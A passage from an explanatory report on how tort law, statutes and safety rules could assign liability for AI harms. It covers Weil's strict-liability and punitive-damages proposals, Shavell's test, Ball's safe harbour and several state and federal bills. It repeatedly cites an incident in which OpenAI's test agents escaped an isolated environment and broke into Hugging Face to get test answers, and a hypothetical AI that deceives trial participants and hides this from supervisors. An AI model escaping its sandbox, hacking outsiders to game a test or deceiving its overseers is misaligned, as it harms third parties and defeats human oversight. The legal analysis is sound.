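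Joint and several liability makes the problem of many hands an advantage for the victim, because each additional wrongdoer is another possible source of payment. It also offers a rough answer to Kiener's dilemma, since the victim can single out one defendant, who can then pursue the rest. Victims will often choose the richest defendant rather than the most culpable, and in AI cases the richest may well be the developer.

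But the rule has no effect until the victim has shown that the defendants are liable. Kiener's Carol and Dan took every reasonable precaution, so they would owe nothing in negligence, even if they and many other careful contributors were all answerable for the harm.

### California's AB 316

A defendant might try to blame the AI itself, as Air Canada did. In 2022 its chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

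In California, any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

Under the statute, a victim still has to prove every part of the case, and CITED, a group that supported the bill, acknowledged that it does not make this easier. Technology trade groups had feared that the bill would stop companies from presenting evidence about how an AI system behaved, or even make them liable if they had taken care. The California Legislature then added a clause that preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties.

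A company therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its AI acted on its own, but it can make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. In a negligence suit over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI could argue that a reasonable company would not have expected its agents to attack an outside business. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact sequence of events, so the warning signs from May would count against OpenAI.

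The bill may also have removed a defence that rarely, if ever, succeeded. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully. The bill's main practical effect may be on businesses that buy AI from others. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that the rule applies to these businesses even if they can see little of how the model works. A hospital sued over a faulty diagnostic tool could not argue that the tool acted autonomously, but it could still argue that the developer was at fault.

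The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of the bill (2025) that courts might come to treat some AI applications as products. Joint and several liability for defective products could then apply to them. The committee thought this would greatly help victims but might limit innovation.

### Overlapping duties

Some lawyers who think responsible parties exist still want to change the rules for holding them liable. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, define a liability gap as a mismatch between legal liability and moral responsibility. A person struck by lightning may have nobody to sue, but this is not a liability gap because nobody was responsible. An autonomous drone that swerves to avoid a passenger plane and crashes into a bystander is a different case. The operator could not influence the manoeuvre,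 and the manufacturer can say that the drone did exactly what it should, but people chose to build and fly it and benefited from doing so.

Custers and colleagues argue that such gaps arise because the law tends to treat design, deployment and use as separate stages. In practice the stages overlap, since developers update models after release and users supply data that improves them. The duties should therefore overlap too, with each party's based on its own faults, the harm it could have prevented and the benefits it received. Someone who cannot fix a danger may still have a duty to report it. At OpenAI, that would have meant passing the May warning on to the leaders who handled the July outage.

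The most important change is that the law would presume everyone involved was liable unless they could show they had no control at all. Each liable party would pay in proportion to its control or influence. Custers and colleagues explicitly reject joint and several liability, under which one party may have to pay all the damages.

This would make a case much easier to prove, but it could make damages harder to collect. If the shares in the $10 million example stayed the same, the victim would again lose the bankrupt deployer's $6 million. A lawmaker could combine the presumption with joint and several liability, though companies with a small role would then face a very large risk.

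Custers and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Parties would argue about their shares, and suing ten of them could cost far more than suing one. Some companies might avoid learning how a system works so that they could later deny having any control over it. The proposal would not close every gap, because it is hard to assign shares of control over behaviour that nobody could predict.

### Layers of intention

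Martin Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, offers a way to work out which decisions a court should examine. Hilbert, a communication scholar who has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media and AI, starts from the fact that a machine-learning system needs a goal before it can learn, and that people choose the goal. They make further choices at each later stage. He divides these choices into five layers, which can be applied to the Hugging Face break-in as follows.

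| Layer | What people decide | Who usually decides | In the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system should optimise | Investors and developer | OpenAI chose the training goals |
| 1. Training | Which data and feedback shape its behaviour | Developer | OpenAI trained one model to be persistent |
| 2. Deployment | Where it runs and with what safeguards | Provider or deployer | OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards |
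| 3. Use | What task to give it | User | OpenAI told the agents to solve the test problems |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to monitor and correct it | User or operator | OpenAI saw warning signs and let testing continue |

At each layer, a court would ask whether the decision belonged to that party, whether the decision caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility the party should bear. Where the harm cannot be divided, Hilbert would apply joint and several liability.

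Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The developer chooses how to make the die but not how any one roll lands, so a court can ask whether the developer accepted unreasonable odds of a harmful result. He maintains that what existing systems do can always be traced to human intentions, because none can replace its goals with ones independent of human choices.

That may be true, but human decisions lie behind nearly every accident involving a machine, including those for which nobody is at fault. Hilbert deals with this by grading each party on what it knew or should have known, which brings the court back to foreseeability and reasonable care. His layers are more useful as a list of places to look for fault, especially when several companies are involved. But in the Hugging Face case, every layer leads back to OpenAI, and the dispute is about how carefully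 the company acted.

Hilbert says that existing law is sufficient for most cases but leaves four gaps. Courts struggle to divide liability among many companies, victims cannot easily prove fault inside an opaque model, some harms appear only after release, and lawsuits take years. For opaque models, he suggests that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care. For cases involving many companies, one of his models is the American vaccine compensation fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60 percent of its awards come through settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay victims quickly, but it might not require anyone to explain what went wrong.

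### Proof and payment

A right to sue is worth only what the victim can expect to collect. In the earlier example of a $10 million loss in a state with several liability, suppose the victim has an even chance of proving the case against all three defendants, and the deployer is bankrupt and cannot pay its 60 percent share. The claim is then worth $2 million on average, before legal fees. Defenders of the view that someone can already be held responsible therefore have to show that victims can usually prove such claims and that defendants can usually pay them.

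## The view that developers should pay however careful they were

Strict liability would make such claims easier to prove, because claimants would not have to show that the developer was careless. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who compares developing advanced AI to keeping a tiger, wants it to cover the harm that AI systems do to third parties. In some cases, he also wants developers to pay for catastrophes that their systems risked causing but did not cause.

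Weil argues that when a company sells access to a model, the company and its customers share the benefits, but strangers bear part of the risk. The product's price does not reflect that risk, so the company takes more risk than it would if it bore all the losses. Governments can tax pollution because they know roughly how much harm a tonne of carbon does, but nobody can put a similar price on a training run. It will often be possible to trace an AI accident to a particular system and its developer, so Weil prefers to make developers pay for the harm afterwards. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he said that developers should be as cautious as they would be if they owned the world.

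### What negligence leaves out

A careful company can still impose substantial risk on other people. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. It won't ask whether the driver needed such a large vehicle, or whether the trip was worth the danger to other road users. A court would probably likewise ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have trained or released the model at all. The victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that not building the system doesn't count as one.

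Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so the usual tests may not be enough. Sometimes the best precaution would be to wait six months for better tools, but negligence law gives a developer little reason to wait.

Negligence law also gives developers little reason to invent new precautions. Suppose a new safety test costs $2 million and would remove a 1 in 100 chance of a $500 million loss to outsiders. The test prevents $5 million of harm on average, so it is worth running. But if no other company runs it, a court is unlikely to call a developer careless for skipping it and saving the $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer would spend $2 million to save $5 million in expected damages.

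A developer that is liable regardless of care still has a financial reason to invest in safety, because it avoids paying for any accident it prevents. Gilrein (2026), speaking for the technology trade group TechNet, made the common complaint to Rhode Island legislators that such liability "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". It does remove one incentive, because a developer can no longer avoid liability by showing that it was careful.

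Weil thinks the Hugging Face break-in shows the risk that remains even when a developer takes reasonable care. OpenAI had written rules forbidding such conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test environment, and the agents still got out. But Weil wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed the warning signs of May and June. A court that knew about those signs might well find OpenAI careless. The case still supports strict liability, but now because Hugging Face could hardly have proved carelessness when only OpenAI held the evidence.

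### Tigers, dynamite and AI models

American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil believes that training and deploying models with unpredictable properties meets this test, and that courts could rule this way without a new law.

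Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, accept that courts could conceivably add advanced AI development to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability, since only a few firms build the most advanced models and the risks might be unusually large. But courts also consider an activity's value to society, and they are slow to add to the list. They usually decline to apply strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object once someone else controls it. For example, a company that sets off dynamite is strictly liable, but the company that manufactured it generally isn't.

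That distinction could have the odd effect of exempting developers that let anyone download their models, while their more cautious competitors remain subject to the rule. A downloaded model is no longer under the developer's control, whereas a model that customers can reach only through the developer's own service in a sense still is. The requirement of physical harm could be another obstacle. The agents at Hugging Face mostly copied data and stole passwords, which a court might not regard as physical harm.

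### Judging the AI as if it were human

Liability could also depend on whether the AI's conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done the same, regardless of how careful the developer was. OpenAI would have had to pay if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, but the law does not count an AI agent as an employee.

If legislators changed that and made developers vicariously liable for their agents, OpenAI would probably be liable for what its agents did at Hugging Face. The agents used unlawful means to pursue the goal OpenAI had given them, a high score on the test, like Weil's nightclub bouncer who works the door too roughly. But if a model picked up a goal during training that its developer never intended, and harmed someone in pursuit of it, the model would be more like the bouncer who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The developer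 would then probably not be vicariously liable, even though many safety researchers think the worst dangers come from models with unintended goals.

Bills in Rhode Island and New York avoid this problem by dropping the comparison with employment, so it does not matter whose goal the AI was pursuing. Under their shared principle, as Weil describes it, a developer is liable when its AI does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, unless the user or a company that modified the model intended the conduct or was negligent about it.

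Many legal wrongs require a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the Rhode Island bill has courts presume that an AI had the required state of mind if a human acting in the same way would have had it. The developer can rebut this presumption, but not by arguing that machines have no mental states.

The bill is less strict than the law on tigers, because the developer can escape strict liability by proving that the AI met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same job. If a self-driving car hits a child who ran out from between parked cars, the developer doesn't have to pay if no careful human could have stopped in time, but it does if the car ran a red light, however thoroughly it tested the software.

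A second defence covers a "capabilities failure". The Rhode Island General Assembly defined this in the 2025 version of the bill as a case in which the model falls short of what the user expected but does nothing that would be negligent or otherwise wrongful in a human adult. An example would be a forecasting model that missed a storm, if no human forecaster would have been at fault for missing it. The developer's care is irrelevant under this bill, but the outcome can depend on whether the model's conduct would count as careful in a human.

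### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Compensation can't deter a company from risking a loss far larger than it could pay. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes using punitive damages to charge the company for that risk when a smaller, related accident reaches court.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives some of them into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. Several participants fall seriously ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the developer was lucky, because a system willing to deceive its supervisors might have done something far worse.

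Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for what each victim should receive on top of ordinary compensation:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the victim's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect, meaning its probability multiplied by its size. The court estimates it from what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the model.
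- CP is the victim's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total harm that the developer could expect to cause and that courts could make it pay for.
- EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the uncollectable risk. If precautions that halve the one also halve the other, EP is 1. If they reduce the uncollectable risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of the same measure across all the injuries that courts could make the developer pay for.

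Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and victims could collect only $100 billion from the developer and its insurers. They could not collect the other $900 billion, so N is a thousandth of that, or $900 million. The release also carries a 1 in 10 chance of a small accident that costs one business $10 million and reaches court. CP is $10 million, and CT, the expected cost of such accidents, is $1 million. CT excludes the $100 billion because the developer would pay it as ordinary damages if the catastrophe happened. If EP and EA are equal, the last fraction is 1.

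S = $900 million × ($10 million / $1 million) × 1 = $9 billion

The developer has a 1 in 10 chance of paying $9 billion, or $900 million on average, which is the same average loss that other people would otherwise bear.

This result depends on reading CT as the harm the developer could have expected before the accident. Weil defines it that way, but he also writes that estimating it only requires working out how much harm the system has actually done. On the second reading, CT would be $10 million, the award would fall to $900 million, and the developer would pay $90 million on average, a tenth of the risk.

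The numerical example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) has the same weakness. In it, 100 participants in the drug trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. These damages make the developer bear the whole risk only if the accident in the trial was certain to happen. If its probability was 1 in 10, each participant would have to receive $200 million.

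Another advantage of dividing by the odds of the accident is that a developer can't lower its average payment just by making small, embarrassing failures rarer while doing nothing about the larger danger. If it halved the chance of the small accident to 1 in 20, the award in the first example would double to $18 billion and its average payment would stay the same. But if it eliminated small accidents entirely, no case would reach court and it would pay nothing. Weil acknowledges this problem, and it is one reason the formula gives weight to whether precautions against small accidents also reduce the large risk.

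The scheme therefore works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. In the example they are 100 times as common. If they were equally rare, the award would be $900 billion, which nobody could pay. Weil says that if small accidents that serve as warnings came to look unlikely, governments might need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

He thinks that courts should consider punitive damages in cases like the Hugging Face break-in. He concedes that the award might be small in that case, because all the evidence suggested that the agents broke in only to get the test answers.

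### The Constitution and the jury

Punitive damages of $9 billion for a $10 million accident would be 900 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits such awards. In 1996 it threw out a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 when BMW sold him a repainted car as new. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid.

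Weil concedes that courts are reluctant to approve high multiples but points out that some have. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm considered in such cases was harm to the person suing, and that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all the victims of Weil's hypothetical catastrophes would be outside the case, which is probably the most serious legal obstacle to his formula.

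American courts also generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil argues that state courts could drop this requirement, but not easily for AI alone, so the change would also affect cases about car crashes and medical errors. He therefore expects the reform to come from legislatures. A statute could remove the requirement just for AI cases, but it could not override the Constitution. Legislators might do better to charge for the risk in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes doing this through a compulsory fee for each large training run.

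Trout also doubts that courts could estimate the risks, and expects their figures to be improvised and erratic. He warns that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that juries already set damages for pain and suffering after hearing rival experts, and that when regulators decide how strict to be, they must estimate the same risks before anything has gone wrong. He adds that individual juries can be quite inaccurate without weakening the incentive for developers to be careful, as long as awards are not systematically too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

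That last reply is weaker than it looks when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, but half of all juries put it at 1 in 100 and the other half at 1 in 10,000. Both groups are wrong by a factor of ten, but their errors don't cancel out. In the example, they would award $90 billion and $900 million, an average of about $45 billion, which is about five times the correct amount. Hindsight may not help much, because Weil wants juries to estimate the risk as it should have looked before the accident. This objection doesn't apply to ordinary strict liability, which requires a jury to value only the harm that actually occurred.

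### Misuse, open models and small firms

A developer might reasonably ask why it should pay when a criminal misuses its model. Courts often excuse a defendant if someone else's misconduct was unforeseeable. AI companies have warned about misuse so often that they will find it hard to call it unforeseeable, but as van der Merwe and colleagues note, some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from foreseeable crimes. Weil thinks guns are different because nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. He objects that under negligence law a developer would probably owe nothing for a huge internet scam that used its model if it had taken the standard precautions, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

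The Rhode Island bill is narrower. Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored an earlier version, told What's Up Newp (2025), a local news site, that it "narrowly focuses on accidental harms". If the user meant to do harm, the victim would still have to prove that the developer was negligent.

Businesses have also complained about the bill's effect on developers who release models for others to adapt. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) told legislators that the original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how people use its model. Gilrein argued that the bill's broad definition of a developer would discourage open-source work. According to BillTrack50's summary, the definition includes anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system, so a three-person firm that adapts a free model to answer dental patients' questions might count as a developer.

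If courts followed Weil's comparison with dynamite, some of these firms would escape strict liability. Suppose one company trains a powerful model, a second fine-tunes it and a third sells it. Weil told AXRP that a victim could potentially sue all three, but a judge would decide which of them had done something abnormally dangerous. Only those companies would face strict liability, and the others would pay only if they were negligent. A legislature could get a similar result by limiting strict liability to the most capable models.

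Under strict liability, an original developer that cannot control a model after release has little excuse, because it can still decide not to release the model. Weil accepts, though, that some effects of open models are too indirect for any lawsuit. For example, a free model might help rivals catch up with a leading company, which then cuts corners to stay ahead. Someone harmed by that company's next product could not plausibly sue whoever released the free model. Weil suggests that governments may need to regulate open models directly.

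Weil argues that strict liability would hold back only products whose expected harm comes close to their benefits. If a product also benefits outsiders, he would rather have the government subsidise it than let its developer leave accident costs to victims. Strict liability works best for companies with plenty of money. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, and a developer could not deploy its model unless it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to do without one. He regards this as a useful check on dangerous products. But an insurer that cannot assess a small firm's risk might turn the firm away even if the risk is low, while a company the size of Google could set the money aside itself.

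### What the bills would do

Politicians often say that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but most of the prominent federal proposals require more than proof that an AI system caused harm.

| Bill | When would a developer have to pay? | Is this strict liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 8052 | When its AI does what would be a legal wrong for a human, and no user or intermediary was at fault | Yes, with defences based on how a human would have acted |
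| New York bill | On the same principle, according to Weil | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act | For careless design, poor warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Partly |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | For failing to take reasonable safeguards against hacking that it had reason to expect | No |

Rhode Island has considered the idea at least twice. In 2025 a committee recommended holding the Senate version for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), and the House version received the same recommendation. Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced the current bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), on February 27, 2026. It went to the House Judiciary Committee, which received the business groups' objections in March. In July, Weil was still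 urging state legislatures to enact the principle behind the Rhode Island and New York bills.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court. The legal blog Drug and Device Law (2025) lists the bill's four routes to liability, two of which are explicitly based on negligence (negligent design and negligent failure to warn).

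A victim claiming defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. This raises the same difficulty that Weil describes with negligence, because keeping a model off the market is not an alternative design. Strict liability under the bill covers a product that was dangerous when sold, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. It might not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never planned to sell that model. Senator Peter Welch joined the bill's sponsors in March 2026, but it has not become law.

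Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, in response to attacks by AI agents. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported that Hawley was pushing for "strict developer liability", but his bill is less strict than that. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would apply federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious, known risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

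Under the bill, developers could face criminal charges as well as civil suits, and Murphy said that the heads of AI companies could go to prison. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop a company's conduct. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that experts on a congressional panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. The bill was still a proposal on November 9, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright.

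Two further proposals exist only as drafts. Senator Marsha Blackburn's, from March 2026, includes both negligence and strict liability claims, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, October 2026).

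If the Hawley-Murphy bill had been law in July, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing how well they could do so. The argument would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable. Someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, either a court after an attack or a regulator beforehand.

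## The view that safety rules should do most of the work

Lawsuits and regulation can both make companies careful, and in the early 1980s the economist Steven Shavell set out a test for choosing between them. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which became a journal article in 1984, asked four questions about any risky activity:

- Who knows more about the risk, the people who create it or the government?
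- Could those people pay for all the harm they might cause?
- How likely are they to escape being sued?
- What would lawsuits and regulation each cost to run?

Shavell generally favoured lawsuits for everyday accidents and direct rules for serious hazards to health or the environment. Many people now think advanced AI belongs with the serious hazards, but they disagree about what should happen to lawsuits. Some would protect developers from lawsuits if they follow safety rules. Others want binding duties mainly because compensation comes too late to undo a catastrophe.

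### Shavell's questions applied to AI

A developer usually knows far more than any official about how its models behave. This favours lawsuits over rules, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use what it knows, whereas a regulator may write rules that don't cover the danger. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly argues against relying on rules alone, because some harms emerge only after people start using a system. No official would have thought to forbid an attack on Hugging Face to get test answers. But a useful rule doesn't always require such foresight. A duty to stop any test in which agents reach the internet without permission would have applied at OpenAI in late May.

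Companies' limited ability to pay favours safety rules. Damages can't fully deter a company from risking a disaster far larger than it could pay for, whereas a safety rule applies however little money the company has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that large firms, as well as individuals, can be unable to pay for the harm they risk causing.

Companies may also escape being sued. The standard remedy, given by Shavell (2008) in *Liability for Accidents*, is to raise damages to offset the lower chance of having to pay them. If victims succeed in only one case in four, courts should award four times the harm, so that the average payment equals the average loss. This fails for a catastrophe, because the company probably couldn't pay even the unmultiplied damages.

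Lawsuits are expensive too. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only after someone is harmed, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies as well. This advantage of lawsuits matters less for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, because only a few companies build them.

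The test therefore favours safety rules for catastrophes, mainly because nobody could pay for the damage. It is less decisive for cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the developer is rich and has admitted that its agents were involved.

Governments can also combine safety rules with liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that this is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators know too little about the risks and companies may escape suit or lack the money to pay damages. For example, a regulator could set a minimum standard that suits the average developer, and the fear of lawsuits would give a developer with an unusually dangerous model a reason to do more. That reason would disappear if meeting the minimum also protected the developer from lawsuits.

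### Dean Ball's safe harbour

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a safe harbour for AI developers, which would protect them from liability if they met stated conditions. He argues that lawsuits waste money, since only about half of what defendants pay reaches the victims, compared with about 85 percent in the American vaccine compensation scheme. He also argues that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever is richest. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If a business used Manus and harmed someone, the easiest company to sue would be Anthropic, even if it had contributed very little to the harm.

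Ball's main concern is liability for misuse by customers. Nobody can sue the phone company because a swindler made a phone call, and he thinks AI will become a basic technology of the same kind. He imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts selling it. If the seller had to pay for all the harm the intelligent apes then did, nobody would stay in the business for long.

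Ball also considers courts too unpredictable to set the first standards for AI. Most cases settle or get dismissed without producing a precedent, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. He worries that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

The comparison with phone companies has limits because an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the safeguards developers should provide. If the developer is immune, the victim of a scam can sue only the scammer, who may be impossible to find.

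Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to take part and which body to use. Certified developers would be immune from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Developers might all choose the most lenient body. To prevent this, Ball proposes that the commission could withdraw a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax bodies, but the commission might hesitate to expose several leading companies to lawsuits because of one competitor's failure.

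The safe harbour wouldn't cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. Fifteen months before it happened, Ball wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a secure test and began defrauding strangers, OpenAI "could and likely should" be liable. In an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he also admits that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. A reader replied that when a careless developer injures a stranger, one of them has to bear the loss, and the developer could have prevented it much more easily. The reader added that if lawsuits cost too much, lawmakers should make them cheaper.

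### Illinois SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois Senate Bill 3444 in February 2026, and OpenAI publicly supported it. The bill would have required much less of developers than Ball would. According to PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site, it would have protected them from civil liability for a "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

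Under the bill, a developer qualified only if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer could black out trade secrets and security details in both documents, and the bill did not require an independent auditor to check them. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations or more than $100 million of computing.

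The thresholds would have made it harder to hold a developer liable for a larger disaster. Suppose a developer carelessly released an agent that broke into a hospital network and shut down equipment. If 99 patients died, their families could sue for negligence, but if 100 died, the families would have to prove that the developer was at least reckless.

OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois lawmakers that the country should avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" in a statement to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI, and that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities typically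 have to pay whatever their state of mind. Weil described the bill as "pretty indefensible".

In April, Cunningham himself said the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, an advocacy group, said 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies. In July, Illinois instead enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315, which requires the largest developers to undergo independent audits.

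### Binding duties in three states

People who want binding duties argue that nobody can compensate the dead, and that a government can act before harm happens. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) attributes a version of this argument to the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, who favour shaping the design of AI systems over compensating victims afterwards.

Three American states now impose such duties on large frontier developers. The Paypers, a trade publication, compares them in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

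| Law | What developers have to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and respect protections for employees who raise concerns | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Meet similar duties and undergo an independent audit every year | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

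These laws mostly require companies to describe their precautions and don't specify how safe a model has to be. A developer that promises little in its safety framework may comply more easily than one that promises a lot, although outsiders can at least criticize a public framework for being weak.

The fines are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's law addresses harms that involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the largest fine for one violation is a thousandth of the smallest amount of damage that counts as catastrophic. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for New York's duties, earns $1 million in less than 18 hours.

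A fine of this kind punishes a company for failing to publish or report something, and victims can still sue over the harm itself. But the fine may be too small to deter even that failure. Suppose a developer would lose $20 million in sales if it reported an incident and had to delay a product. Paying a $1 million fine would be cheaper than reporting, even if the developer were certain to be caught. The duty to report works only if the developer also fears lawsuits, bad publicity or tougher rules.

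Compliance can also depend on how a law defines a frontier model. Ball points out that thresholds based on the computing used in training missed early reasoning models, which were among the most capable. He would regulate the company instead, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. That would cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

### The "morally binding" pledge

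The White House prefers voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. A developer should have the following:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
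- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that a company that ignores the accord may face criticism from politicians, investors and the public, but that the accord creates no penalties and gives the government no new power to block a model. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time".

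At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could decide to stop being morally bound, Krishnan reported. The pledge is weakest in the cases where a rule is needed under Shavell's test. A developer that would gain a lot from skipping a precaution, and could never pay for the resulting disaster, needs an outside reason to take that precaution. But according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, the accord marked a change for the administration, whose officials had been suspicious of independent evaluators.

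### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but wants legislation as well. On November 30 he published five principles for a federal law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises:

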